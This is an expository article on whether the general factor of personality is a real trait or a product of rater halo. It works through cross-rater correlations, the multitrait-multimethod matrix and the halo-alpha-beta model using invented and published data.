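# Cross-rater correlations as a test of the general factor of personality

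## What the general factor of personality is and why one rater cannot settle it

The general factor of personality is a proposed single dimension that raises or lowers a person's main traits together, toward their desirable or undesirable ends. Psychologists proposed it to explain the common finding that people who score as hard-working on a questionnaire are somewhat more likely than chance to score as friendly, calm and curious too. Some think the cause is a real difference between people in a quality that improves all their traits, while others think raters form a good or bad opinion of someone and let it influence every answer. Ratings from one person fit both explanations, so researchers compare how several people rate the same individual.

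### Five scores and one factor

Most personality inventories measure the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (many inventories score its reverse, neuroticism) and openness. Suppose Paul rates his colleague Marta on all five. On a scale from 1 to 5, he gives her 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4, in an office where the usual score is 3. Marta is the target and Paul is the rater; if Marta had rated herself, she would be both. From the form alone, someone might conclude that Marta is an admirable person, or that Paul is fond of her.

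Suppose 200 employees each get a personality rating from one colleague. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (perfectly opposed). If employees who score high on agreeableness also tend to score high on conscientiousness, the two traits correlate positively. This is a within-rater correlation, because each employee's two scores came from the same rater.

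Psychologists often summarise a table of such correlations with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they infer from the correlations. A score's loading is the strength of its link to the latent variable. If the scores have only one latent variable in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings, so two traits that each load .5 should correlate .25. The square of a loading is the share of the score's variance (its spread across people) that the latent variable accounts for.

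The Big Five correlations in Musek's *The General Factor of Personality* (2017) show how this works in practice. The first factor he extracted had loadings of .71 for emotional stability, .59 for agreeableness, .50 for extraversion, .43 for conscientiousness and .16 for openness. The table lists each observed correlation, with neuroticism reversed, beside the product of the two traits' loadings.

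| Pair of traits | Observed correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | .44 | .42 |
| Extraversion, emotional stability | .34 | .36 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | .30 | .31 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | .27 | .30 |
| Extraversion, conscientiousness | .25 | .22 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .24 | .25 |
| Extraversion, openness | .23 | .08 |
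| Conscientiousness, openness | .10 | .07 |
| Emotional stability, openness | .08 | .11 |
| Agreeableness, openness | .01 | .09 |

One factor reproduces the first six correlations to within about .03. It does worse with openness, which goes with extraversion and with little else. Averaged over the five traits, the factor accounts for about 26% of the variance. That is toward the lower end of the usual range of 20 to 60% given by Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*

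### How the idea arose

In 1887 Francis Galton, whose work also led to the correlation coefficient, published a study of temper in English families, which reappeared as an appendix to *Natural Inheritance*. He used family records that described the temper of 1,981 people, and sorted the compilers' words into 15 for good temper and 46 for bad. He counted "timid" and "submissive" as good temper and "decisive" as bad, along with "sulky" and "vindictive", so his sorting seems to have followed approval at least as much as any single trait.

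Galton also suspected that his raters might be biased. If compilers had been lenient toward their nearest relatives, they should have rated parents and children as better-tempered than uncles and aunts. In Galton's figures, about 52% of the direct line had good tempers, only slightly more than the 49% of uncles and aunts, and he saw little sign that affection, respect or fear had biased the records. But his check compared different relatives in the same records, not two independent accounts of one relative, so it could not detect a compiler who thought too well of the whole family.

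*The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* credits Webb with the first formal test of the general factor, in 1915. Webb found a general factor in ratings of boys and young men and labelled it *w*, for will. Five years later the American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave a reason to distrust such findings. Army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities correlated more highly than he thought credible, and he blamed a "halo" of general merit around each man. Halo is a rater's tendency to judge a person too favourably or too unfavourably on every trait at once. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, explains that judges rate people they like high on every favourable ability and people they dislike low, which makes unrelated abilities correlate.

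The modern debate began in 1997, when John Digman analysed Big Five correlations from 14 earlier samples and found two broader factors. Alpha, which later authors renamed stability, joins agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Beta, or plasticity, joins extraversion and openness. According to *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), the scores came from teachers in five samples, peers in two, and self-ratings or standard questionnaires in the other seven, so each sample relied on one kind of rater. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed the same 14 sets of correlations and found that in almost all of them the two-factor model fitted poorly or gave improper solutions, meaning estimates with impossible values such as a negative variance.

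In 2007, Musek reported a single factor above alpha and beta, based on three samples and three different inventories. He called it the "Big One" and wrote, as quoted by the British Psychological Society, that it "unifies positive aspects of conformity (stability) and non-conformity (plasticity)".

A year later, Rushton and Irwing (2008), in *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) from two meta-analyses*, reanalyzed Digman's 14 samples (4,496 people in all). They reported a general factor that explained 45% of the reliable variance, a figure advocates have often repeated. In a second data set, built from four inventories, the general factor explained 44%. They thought that factors this strong, found in large data sets with well-fitting models, were unlikely to be artifacts.

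The 45% appears to be the general factor's share of the variance in alpha and beta, not in the Big Five, because the factor loaded .67 on each and .67 squared is .45. The factor affects a single trait only through alpha or beta, so its loading on that trait is .67 multiplied by the trait's own loading on alpha or beta. Given the trait loadings that Rushton and Irwing report (.55 to .77), the general factor accounts for roughly 14 to 27% of the variance in any one trait. The two loadings of .67 also give no more information than a single correlation of .45 between alpha and beta, so *The Overall Strength of the GFP* gives one set of fit statistics for both the model with a general factor on top and the model in which alpha and beta merely correlate.

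The same chapter reports the factor's strength in 21 data sets using omega hierarchical, which here is the share of the variance in a total of the five trait scores that is due to the general factor. The values ranged from .33 (in Digman's data) to .76 when the analysis assumed three lower factors, and from .07 to .67 when it assumed two.

### Something in the person, or something in the rater

On the substantive account, the general factor is a quality of the person being rated. Van der Linden and colleagues identify it with social effectiveness or emotional intelligence, meaning that a person knows how emotions and social situations work and is able and willing to act on that knowledge. If two people have the same inborn tendency to anxiety, the one with more emotional intelligence manages the anxiety better, behaves more calmly and scores higher on emotional stability. The same skill makes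 that person easier to get along with, more dependable and less rigid, so the other scores rise too. Individual profiles can still vary, so a person can be friendly and slightly lazy.

The main evidence for this account is that studies have linked the general factor to outcomes outside the questionnaire, including job performance, delinquency, leadership and social status. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the factor would be unlikely to have any effect in real life if it were only bias. In a meta-analysis they cite, extraversion correlated .15 with job performance, but −.01 after the analysts removed the general factor.

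On the bias account, the common element comes from the rater. People overrate their friends, or, when rating themselves, have a flattering self-image or want to make a good impression. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a blog post by a co-author of the halo-alpha-beta model (which treats halo as a factor separate from alpha and beta), takes the evaluative part of ratings to be bias and not a real link among the Big Five. The post also criticizes Rushton for confusing a factor with a total score. Marta's five ratings have a total whether or not a common factor produced them.

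Attempts to remove the bias from a single rater's answers have not settled the debate. One approach is to word the questions more neutrally. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* found no support for an evaluative factor in one less evaluative inventory, while every other inventory in the study had a rather strong higher-order factor. But Van der Linden and colleagues reply that neutral wording probably also removes real, socially desirable behaviour. Another approach is to measure social desirability separately and subtract it. When Musek did this, the factor remained, though the loadings shifted somewhat (emotional stability fell from .71 to .61, extraversion rose from .50 to .59). He took this as evidence against bias. But he also thinks social desirability is probably more a trait than a way of answering, and if he is right, it is unclear how much of what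 he subtracted was bias.

The traits may also be truly correlated without having a single common cause, a possibility that neither side's preferred explanation covers. Van der Linden and colleagues report that Ashton and colleagues trace the correlations to links among narrower traits beneath the Big Five. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, makes a comparison with body size. Nineteen body measurements from the United States Air Force yield a general factor very like the one psychologists find in ability tests, but that factor is a summary of the measurements, and nobody thinks that "bigness" causes long arms.

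### Why the same ratings fit both

If the raters of the 200 employees are free of bias and a real general factor loads .5 on every trait, each pair of traits correlates .5 × .5 = .25. If the employees' traits are unrelated but the raters' halo loads .5 on every score, each pair of scores also correlates .25. If a real factor and an independent halo each load about .354 on every score, each contributes .125, and the correlation is again .25. Someone who had only the 200 forms could not tell which of these three cases produced them.

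More generally, suppose a trait has loading *a* on the real factor and loading *h* on halo. If the two influences are independent, the within-rater correlation between traits 1 and 2 is *a*₁*a*₂ + *h*₁*h*₂, and we can observe only the sum. Uneven loadings do little to separate the two terms, because either halo or social effectiveness might affect agreeableness more than openness.

A larger sample does not help either, since it only estimates the .25 more precisely. *The General Factor of Personality* (Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) pooled 212 samples with 144,117 people and found support for alpha, beta and a general factor. This is strong evidence that the correlations exist, but it does not show what causes them. Good model fit does not show the cause either. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, a model with a general factor of personality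 and a model with an evaluative factor had "an almost identical fit".

The ambiguity is equally a problem for people who attribute every high correlation to halo. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, concludes that researchers had not managed to separate true halo (real overlap among the qualities) from illusory halo, which the rater adds. It recommends a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

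Links with job performance are better evidence because they bring in information from beyond the original rater. They are good evidence that the ratings contain some truth about the targets, but weaker evidence that one quality raises all five traits. A total that includes conscientiousness will predict job performance even if conscientiousness is the only trait that matters.

### What a second rater adds

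Suppose that Marta's sister rates her too. The case for using the sister's ratings to test the general factor rests on three premises:

1. A real general factor belongs to the target, so it is there whoever fills in the form.
2. What belongs to the target should be visible to more than one rater.
3. The biases of different raters are largely independent, so that Paul's fondness for Marta is little guide to her sister's opinion of her.

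If all three premises hold, a second rater lets us distinguish the offices that looked identical. We pair Paul's rating of Marta's agreeableness with her sister's rating of her conscientiousness, and do the same for the other 199 employees. In the idealised case where both raters see the traits equally well, the correlation across these pairs is still .25 if the general factor is real, zero if there is only halo, and .125 in the mixed office. Each premise can be challenged, if only because people keep some things private and those who know them trade opinions.

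## Which correlations between raters test the claim

Psychologists compare several raters using a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* to check whether tests measure what their makers intend. The matrix contains every correlation among several traits, each measured by several methods. A method can be a questionnaire, a laboratory task or, as here, a rater. Only some of the correlations bear on the general factor of personality, and they are hard to interpret without comparing them with the others.

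### The blocks of the matrix

The smallest useful matrix has two traits and two raters. Suppose a colleague and a relative of each of the 200 employees rate that employee's agreeableness and conscientiousness. The four sets of scores then correlate as follows.

| | Colleague: agreeableness | Colleague: conscientiousness | Relative: agreeableness | Relative: conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
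| Colleague: agreeableness | reliability | | | |
| Colleague: conscientiousness | *w* | reliability | | |
| Relative: agreeableness | *c* | *h* | reliability | |
| Relative: conscientiousness | *h* | *c* | *w* | reliability |

Reliability is how closely a measure agrees with a repetition of itself. The within-rater correlation, *w*, joins two traits as one rater scored them, and Campbell and Fiske call the triangle of such entries "heterotrait-monomethod". Same-trait agreement, *c*, joins two raters' scores for one trait, and these entries form the "validity diagonal". The cross-trait cross-rater correlation, *h*, joins one trait from one rater with a different trait from the other. (In the previous section *h* stood for a loading on halo. From here on it stands for this correlation.)

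With five traits and three raters, the matrix has 105 correlations: 30 between different traits rated by the same rater, 15 between different raters' ratings of the same trait, and 60 between different traits rated by different raters. With only one rater, it has 10.

Campbell and Fiske wanted to know whether a test measures its own trait and not something else, and they proposed four criteria:

1. Same-trait agreement should be clearly above zero.
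2. It should exceed the cross-trait cross-rater correlations in its row and column.
3. It should exceed the within-rater correlations for the same trait.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar in every triangle.

A high *h* counts against the claim that two tests measure different things, but it is what someone who proposes a general factor predicts. Campbell and Fiske noted that traits which are really related will also correlate positively across methods. The fourth criterion is of little use for testing a general factor because it concerns the pattern of correlations. If halo adds .20 to every within-rater correlation, their level rises but the pattern stays the same.

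They also explained how to estimate the method's contribution to a correlation. If the measures are about equally reliable, it is the difference between a within-rater correlation and its cross-rater counterpart. In their invented example, traits A and B correlate .51 when one method measures both and .22 when the methods differ, so the method contributes .29.

One of Campbell and Fiske's real examples resembles the dispute over the general factor. Burwen and Campbell had measured the attitudes of 57 people toward their father and their boss, by interview and by a checklist of descriptive words. In the interviews the two attitudes correlated .64, as would be expected if people had a general attitude toward authority. But attitude toward the father in the interview correlated only .19 with attitude toward the boss on the checklist, and attitude toward the boss in the interview correlated only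 .08 with attitude toward the father on the checklist. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no evidence of a general attitude. However, the interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated −.10 with each other, so the low correlations between boss and father across methods cannot show much about how the two attitudes are related. Personality ratings raise the same difficulty, as discussed below.

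The best personality data in the 1959 paper came from 124 first-year clinical psychology students. Each student rated themselves and three teammates they had lived with for six days, and each student's teammate score was the median of the three teammates' ratings. The table shows five of the 22 traits, with self-ratings in the rows and teammate ratings in the columns.

| Self \ Teammates | Assertive | Cheerful | Serious | Unshakable poise | Broad interests |
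|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | **.46** | .36 | −.15 | .12 | .23 |
| Cheerful | .09 | **.24** | −.25 | −.11 | −.03 |
| Serious | −.04 | −.11 | **.31** | .06 | .06 |
| Unshakable poise | .10 | .15 | .00 | **.14** | −.03 |
| Broad interests | .27 | .12 | −.07 | .05 | **.35** |

The correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait, in bold, average .30. The correlations above the diagonal differ from those below it. For example, students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .36 with their teammates' ratings of their cheerfulness, but their ratings of their own cheerfulness correlated only .09 with their teammates' ratings of their assertiveness.

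### How the test follows

Suppose that each score has two parts. One part is the trait, as far as other raters can see it too. The other part is everything peculiar to this rater, including halo, misjudgement and knowledge that nobody else has. If every score has a variance of 1 and the trait accounts for a share *c* of it, the score's loading on the trait is √*c*. Let *f* be the true correlation between two traits, and let *m* be the covariance between the rater-specific parts of one rater's two scores. (Covariance is the unstandardised form of correlation.) Then:

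- Two raters who score the same trait have only the trait in common, so their scores correlate √*c* × √*c* = *c*.
- Two raters who score different traits are linked only through the correlation between those traits, so *h* = √*c* × *f* × √*c* = *cf*.
- One rater who scores different traits adds the rater-specific covariance to that link, so *w* = *cf* + *m*.

Therefore *f* = *h*/*c* and *m* = *w* − *h*. The second equation is Campbell and Fiske's rule for the contribution of the method. The ratio *h*/*w* is the share of the within-rater correlation that remains when the two scores come from different raters.

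In the mixed office of the previous section, real differences and halo each contributed .125 to a within-rater correlation of .25. If same-trait agreement is .50, the cross-trait cross-rater correlation of .125 gives *f* = .25 and *h*/*w* = .50. In the office with only halo, *h* is zero and so are both ratios. Where the rater-specific parts of different traits are unrelated, *m* is zero and *h* equals *w*, so the correlation between traits is as high across raters as within one rater.

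If *c* = .50 and *h* = .10, the true correlation, *h*/*c*, is .20 regardless of the raters' halo. But the surviving share, *h*/*w*, is 1 if the within-rater correlation is also .10, and only .25 if it is .40. This share can therefore be small even when the traits are really correlated, if halo greatly inflates the within-rater correlation.

The derivation assumes that all traits load equally on the scores, which is seldom true. Teammates could see assertiveness much better than poise. For a single pair of traits we can do without the assumption by using both cross-rater cells. If *h*₁₂ pairs trait 1 from the first rater with trait 2 from the second, and *h*₂₁ is the reverse, all the unequal loadings cancel in

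*f* = √(*h*₁₂*h*₂₁ / *c*₁*c*₂).

For assertive and cheerful, this gives √(.36 × .09 / (.46 × .24)), or about .54. The two cross-rater correlations average .23, about three quarters of the .30 average for the two within-rater correlations (.37 for teammates, .23 for self). Assertive and cheerful people both score as extraverts on most modern inventories, so we should expect a real correlation, and it is reassuring that the test can detect one.

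A more serious assumption is that the rater-specific parts are independent across raters. If both raters share a bias in a target's favour, it raises both *h* and *c*. Campbell and Fiske warn that a cross-rater correlation of zero can also mislead, because a negative correlation between the traits may cancel a positive one between the methods. In their own data, the assessment staff had seen the self-ratings and teammate ratings before making theirs. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated .71, compared with .46 for teammate and self-ratings, and some of the extra agreement may have come from staff seeing the teammates' ratings.

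Random error does less harm because it largely cancels in the two ratios used here. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that raw correlations mix the relations between traits and methods with measurement error, and they recommend estimating the whole matrix among latent variables, each measured by several questions. But if all the scores are equally unreliable, *c*, *h* and *w* shrink by the same proportion, so their ratios don't change. If one rater is less reliable than the other, *h*/*c* is still unchanged, and so is *h*/*w* as long as *w* is the geometric mean of the two raters' values (the square root of their product). Error also makes each correlation smaller relative to its sampling error, so a study needs more people.

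*m* can also reflect real differences in what each rater sees, not only bias. Marsh and colleagues stress that what researchers label a method effect may be meaningful in itself. Suppose Marta is kind and careful at work but neither at home. Her colleague's high ratings on both traits are accurate, even though her sister, who sees her at home, would dispute them. The test measures how much of the correlation comes from what raters see in common.

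### Self, peers and parents

Biesanz and West (2004), in *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, made this comparison for the Big Five, using ratings by the targets themselves, by peers and by parents. The different kinds of rater agreed about single traits (*c* was positive), and the traits correlated moderately in the self-ratings (*w* was positive). But Biesanz and West found no evidence that one trait correlates with another across kinds of rater (that *h* differs from zero). They concluded that Big Five scores from a single informant correlate, while scores from diverse informants tend to be much closer to independent.

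How much such a result matters depends on how large *h* should have been. Suppose that in a study of 250 targets, two raters' scores for the same trait correlate .40, and one rater's scores for different traits correlate .30. If the within-rater correlation came entirely from traits that both raters see, *f* would have to be .30/.40, or .75, and the five traits would be close to a single trait.

A more moderate version of the claim is that the traits truly correlate .30, as they do for a single rater, and that raters disagree because each sees only part of the person. The rater-specific part of the ratings then contains real information with the same structure as the rest. On this version, *h* should be .40 × .30, or .12, which is a fairer target for the test than .30.

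Sampling error limits what the invented study could detect. With 250 targets, the standard error (typical sampling error) is about .06 for a single correlation near zero and roughly .03 for the average over the 20 cross-trait cells. An average of .12 would be easy to detect. If the true correlation were only .10, the expected average would be .04, and the study would probably miss it. A null result is therefore stronger evidence against a strong general factor than against a weak one.

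Agreement between the raters also matters. According to Mottus, self-ratings on the Big Five typically correlate between .39 and .62 with ratings by people who know the target well. Raters tend to agree less on single adjectives than on whole phrases, perhaps because they can easily take a word such as "bold" in different senses.

Low agreement shrinks *h*, because *h* = *cf*. Dividing *h* by *c* corrects for this but also enlarges the sampling error. In the invented study, the standard error of *f* is about .07 with agreement of .40 and would be about .05 with agreement of .60.

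Low agreement can also mislead in a way the division does not correct. If raters who know a target poorly pick up only the most visible and least evaluative part of each trait, those parts may correlate less strongly than the whole traits do. Ratings from better-informed raters would then give a higher *f* as well as a higher *c*. Testing this requires data from raters who differ in how well they know the target.

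Biesanz and West also compared self-ratings from three occasions. The ratings were stable, and the traits were moderately correlated. These correlations held across occasions, but there was no evidence of them across raters. This rules out passing moods as the main source of the within-rater correlation, which could still come from a lasting habit of self-flattery or from lasting self-knowledge that other people lack.

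### The pairs that join alpha to beta

An average over all pairs of traits can be positive without any general factor. The five traits form ten pairs, of which three are within alpha, one is within beta, and six join an alpha trait to a beta trait.

Suppose that alpha and beta are real but unrelated, and that traits within each of them correlate .30. The four pairs of traits within a factor then have *f* = .30 and the other six have *f* = 0, so the average is .12. Someone who looked only at the average would report a weak general factor where there is none. A general factor has to raise all five traits, so it must also make alpha traits correlate with beta traits. In the block for two raters, 12 of the 20 cross-trait cells pair an alpha trait with a beta trait, and these test the claim most directly.

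The expected size of these correlations can be estimated from Rushton and Irwing's model, in which alpha and beta correlate .45. If a typical trait loading is .65, two traits within one factor should correlate about .42 (.65 × .65), and an alpha trait should correlate about .19 with a beta trait (.42 × .45). If the model describes the traits themselves, and raters agree only as well as the clinical psychology students and their teammates did (.30), the cross-rater correlations should be .30 times as large, or about .13 within a factor and .06 between factors.

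A correlation of .06 is hard to detect. With 250 targets and one pair of raters, the average of the 12 cells has a standard error of about .03, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. If agreement between raters were .50, the expected correlation would rise to about .10 and the test would be much more decisive. Good agreement therefore matters even more here than in the search for alpha and beta.

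Among the traits rated in the clinical psychology students, a modern sorting puts assertive and cheerful under extraversion, broad interests under openness, and unshakable poise under emotional stability. The four cross-rater correlations between an extraversion trait and broad interests, all within beta, average .15. The six between poise and the other three traits, which link alpha to beta, average .05. But self-ratings and teammate ratings of poise correlated only .14, which would have lowered those six correlations in any case. Correcting for agreement raises the two averages to roughly .4 and .2, and with 124 students the .2 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

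DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction in *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, using meta-analytic data and samples from the United States and Croatia. They used multiple raters to remove bias, corrected for people's tendency to agree with any statement, and let each question or scale reflect more than one trait, so that mixed content would not be mistaken for a correlation between traits. After all three corrections, the Big Five still correlated in the pattern of alpha and beta. Alpha and beta did not consistently correlate with each other, which DeYoung and colleagues count as some evidence against a general factor.

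This result conflicts with Biesanz and West on the correlations within alpha and beta, because they found no evidence that any of the Big Five correlate across different kinds of informant. Both studies count against a general factor. The argument here comes from researchers who defend higher-order factors. They accept that correlations among the traits can be real, but still find that the ones a general factor needs are unreliable.

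### Comparing total scores instead

Defenders of the general factor think that this kind of analysis is unfair. Van der Linden and colleagues make this complaint about two earlier studies, by Riemann and Kandler and by Chang and colleagues, which they say controlled for the overlap between self-ratings and other people's ratings on the Big Five traits. They argue that controlling for this overlap also removes the general factor, because the general factor is partly present in each of the five traits. They recommend the more direct method of computing one general-factor score from the self-ratings and another from the other person's ratings, then correlating the two.

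To estimate *f*, we treat what raters share on each trait as the trait, and then test whether the traits correlate with each other, so a real general factor would show up in the estimate. With *c* = .50 and *f* = .25, the cross-rater correlations are .125, and no step in the calculation removes them. The complaint would be right about a different procedure, in which we first subtracted from every score whatever the two raters agree on and then tested whether the remaining general-factor scores correlate. We would find no correlation even if the factor were real.

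The recommended alternative has a problem of its own, which becomes visible when we write out the correlation between two totals. Take *k* traits with a variance of 1 each and add them up. The variance of one rater's total is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*w*, since each trait contributes its own variance and each pair of traits contributes its within-rater correlation twice. The covariance between the two raters' totals is *kc* + *k*(*k* − 1)*h*. Dividing one by the other, and cancelling *k*, gives the correlation of the total scores:

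(*c* + (*k* − 1)*h*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*w*).

If the traits are unrelated, *h* is zero, but the formula still gives *c* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*w*), which is positive whenever raters agree about single traits. With five unrelated traits, agreement of .50 and no halo, the totals correlate .50. This correlation reflects only the fact that two people who agree about how friendly, careful, calm, outgoing and curious Marta is will also agree about the sum. General-factor scores usually weight the traits by their loadings rather than equally, but the same-trait terms enter in the same way.

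The table shows what different explanations of the within-rater correlation predict for the totals of five traits in the invented study, where *c* is .40 and *w* is .30.

| Source of the within-rater correlation | *f* | *h* | Correlation of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only traits that both raters see | .75 | .30 | .73 |
| Traits that truly correlate .30, which each rater sees in part | .30 | .12 | .40 |
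| Only the rater-specific parts | 0 | 0 | .18 |

In the second row, the totals agree exactly as well as the single traits do. The correlation of totals exceeds *c* only if *h* is greater than *cw*, or equivalently, if *f* is greater than *w*. So adding up the traits improves agreement only when the traits correlate more strongly in the targets than they do in one rater's scores. In the third row, adding them up makes agreement worse, because what is peculiar to each rater grows faster in the total than what the raters share.

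The data from the clinical psychology students show that totals can agree better than single traits even when a general factor contributes little. If we exclude seriousness because it is not plainly desirable, the other four traits have averages of *c* = .30, *w* = .24 and *h* = .11 for self and teammates, and the formula gives a correlation of about .37 for the totals. A little under half of this (.17) comes from the same-trait cells. Most of the rest comes from pairs among assertiveness, cheerfulness and broad interests, which all belong to beta. The cells pairing poise with those three add only about .04, though the low agreement on poise reduces that figure.

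Readers can therefore judge any reported correlation between self-rated and other-rated general factors by comparing it with the average agreement on single traits in the same data. Van der Linden and colleagues write of "substantial overlap between raters", and cite Dunkel and colleagues (2016), Oltmanns and colleagues (2018) and Rushton and colleagues (2009), but they give neither the correlations nor the agreement on single traits. A total-score correlation of .40 would be unremarkable if raters' scores on each trait correlated at .50. If those scores correlated at only .30, a total-score correlation of .40 would be good evidence that the traits correlate, though it could still come from alpha and beta separately rather than from one factor above them.

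The same shortcut appears in research on mental disorders, where some psychologists propose a general factor behind all kinds of symptoms. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* notes that if ratings reflected only rater bias, those from different reporters should hardly correlate. In the manual of the Child Behavior Checklist, total problem scores from children, parents and teachers correlate .54 on average, ranging from .21 to .80 depending on the pair. The paper acknowledges that parents may have formed a shared opinion by talking to each other. It adds that in five samples of adults, people who scored high on a general dimension of self-reported symptoms also seemed more distressed and impaired to independent observers.

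These findings are good evidence against the view that ratings contain only bias. They are weaker evidence for a single dimension of disorder, because raters who agree about many separate problems will also agree about their number. The same-trait part of the formula shrinks as a scale covers more traits. With *c* = .40 and *w* = .30, it contributes .18 to the correlation for a total of 5 traits and only .04 for a total of 30, and the correlation of totals then approaches *h*/*w*. But 30 scales rarely measure 30 different traits, since several will measure aspects of anxiety and several aspects of aggression, and pairs within each group can raise *h* without a general factor.

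Defenders of the general factor are still right that a total score can contain real information about the person. *Self-report based General Factor of Personality as socially-desirable responding, positive self-evaluation* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2016) compared self-reported general-factor scores with measures of socially desirable responding, positive self-evaluation and social effectiveness. All three accounted for part of the variation in the scores, and social effectiveness often accounted for the most, which is hard to explain if the scores reflect only self-flattery.

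Raters can agree on a score, and the score can be useful for prediction, even if it has no single cause. Suppose a school adds up pupils' marks in five subjects whose marks are uncorrelated, and two examiners mark every paper. The examiners' totals will agree, and the total may predict who does well in a job that requires all five subjects, so an employer could reasonably use it. If the marks had a common cause, raising it would improve all five, but here teaching a pupil more geography would raise only the geography mark.

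## Separating traits from rater bias: the halo-alpha-beta model and its alternatives

The formulas *f* = *h*/*c* and *m* = *w* − *h* apply to one pair of traits at a time. A researcher with ratings of all five traits can instead fit one model to the whole matrix and test whether what each rater adds behaves like halo. *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) combined Thorndike's halo with Digman's alpha and beta in such a model. On his blog, Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack describes the model as a compromise with Colin DeYoung, who reviewed the manuscript and wanted it to include alpha and beta. DeYoung later posted his reviews in the comments, and they contain most of the objections that a user of the model has to answer.

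### The equations

One equation describes a rating and another describes the trait behind it:

- *X* = *tT* + *qH* + *e*
- *T* = *pA* + *u* for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, or *T* = *pB* + *u* for extraversion and openness

*X* is one rater's score for one trait of one target. *T* is the target's true level of that trait, and *H* is the rater's halo toward the target, which enters all five of the rater's scores. The error, *e*, covers everything else specific to that score. *A* and *B* are the target's levels of alpha and beta, and *u* is the part of the trait that neither explains. The score's loadings on the trait and on halo are *t* and *q*, and *p* is the trait's loading on alpha or beta. *X*, *T*, *H*, *A* and *B* all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) above the mean.

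Paul's rating of Marta's agreeableness can be worked out using invented loadings of *t* = .7, *q* = .5 and *p* = .6. Suppose Marta is one standard deviation above average on alpha, which contributes .60 to her true agreeableness, and the remainder contributes .20, for a total of .80. This adds .7 × .80 = .56 to Paul's rating. Paul is fonder of her than most people are of their colleagues (*H* = 1.5), which adds .5 × 1.5 = .75. With an error of −.06, the rating is 1.25 standard deviations above the office average. If that average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.8 of a point, the rating is 4, which is what Paul wrote on the form.

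Marta's sister rates the same agreeableness, so the trait contributes .56 again. But the sister is exasperated with Marta (*H* = −1), which subtracts .50. With no error, the sister's rating is .06, or about 3 on the rating scale. The two raters differ by a whole point even though both see the trait equally well.

### Two places for a general factor

In the original model, alpha, beta and halo are uncorrelated. A general factor could still enter in two ways. Alpha and beta might have a correlation, φ. Or two raters' halos toward the same target might have a correlation, ρ, if what looks like Paul's fondness for Marta is partly a response to some quality in her that her sister also sees. If the loadings are the same for every trait and rater, the equations imply the correlations below. Both numerical columns set ρ to zero, and the last sets φ to .45, the value from Rushton and Irwing's model.

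| Scores compared | Formula | φ = 0 | φ = .45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different raters | *t*² + *q*²ρ | .49 | .49 |
| Two alpha traits, same rater | *t*²*p*² + *q*² | .43 | .43 |
| An alpha and a beta trait, same rater | *t*²*p*²φ + *q*² | .25 | .33 |
| Two alpha traits, different raters | *t*²*p*² + *q*²ρ | .18 | .18 |
| An alpha and a beta trait, different raters | *t*²*p*²φ + *q*²ρ | 0 | .08 |

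A general factor shows up in the bottom row, but either φ or ρ can raise the values there, and we can't determine which is responsible from the rest of the table. If alpha and beta are unrelated but the halos of different raters correlate .24, loadings of about *t* = .64, *q* = .57 and *p* = .49 reproduce every number in the last column. So when loadings are equal, a model that leaves both φ and ρ free has infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. Unequal loadings help a little in principle, but estimates that depend on small differences between loadings are unstable.

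A researcher therefore has to fix one of the two at zero. The test for a general factor still works as long as the other is free, since a real general factor will then appear in its estimate. But the researcher cannot tell from the estimate whether the raters agree because of a real quality or a shared prejudice.

### What the tests of halo found

In four analyses of multi-rater data, Anusic and colleagues found moderate convergent validity for alpha and beta, meaning that the factors recovered from different raters' scores agreed moderately. Because the model keeps alpha and beta uncorrelated, a real general factor should have appeared as agreement between raters' halo factors, but halo was mostly specific to each rater.

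However, a halo that is mainly peculiar to the rater could still conceal a general factor of the strength Rushton and Irwing proposed. In the example above, a halo correlation of only .24, which makes the halo about three quarters peculiar to the rater, had the same effect as an alpha-beta correlation of .45. The result rules out a general factor that accounts for most of the correlations among a single rater's ratings. Whether it rules out a weaker one depends on exactly how strongly raters' halos correlate and on the loadings.

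The second study compared halo with a separate measure of bias. According to DeYoung's review of the revised manuscript, people rated their own intelligence, attractiveness, athletic ability and knowledge of trivia. We have little reason to expect people who are good at sport to know a lot of trivia too, so the study used what these self-ratings had in common as an index of self-flattery. Halo correlated strongly with this index, which DeYoung found compelling. But he warned that self-rated intelligence has some validity and belongs partly to openness, so the overlap may not all be bias.

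Kim and Sasaki (2024), in *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being*, repeated the comparison with 225 students in Canada. The students filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and predicted how well they would do in an intelligence test, a standing jump, a geography test and a trivia quiz, and how attractive others would find their photograph. The association between halo and the bias measure was positive, at 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.44. This is probably not a correlation of .30, because the other coefficients that Kim and Sasaki report in the same form are unstandardised. (Halo predicted life satisfaction with a coefficient of 1.33, for instance, while the standardised value in a closely related model was .63.)

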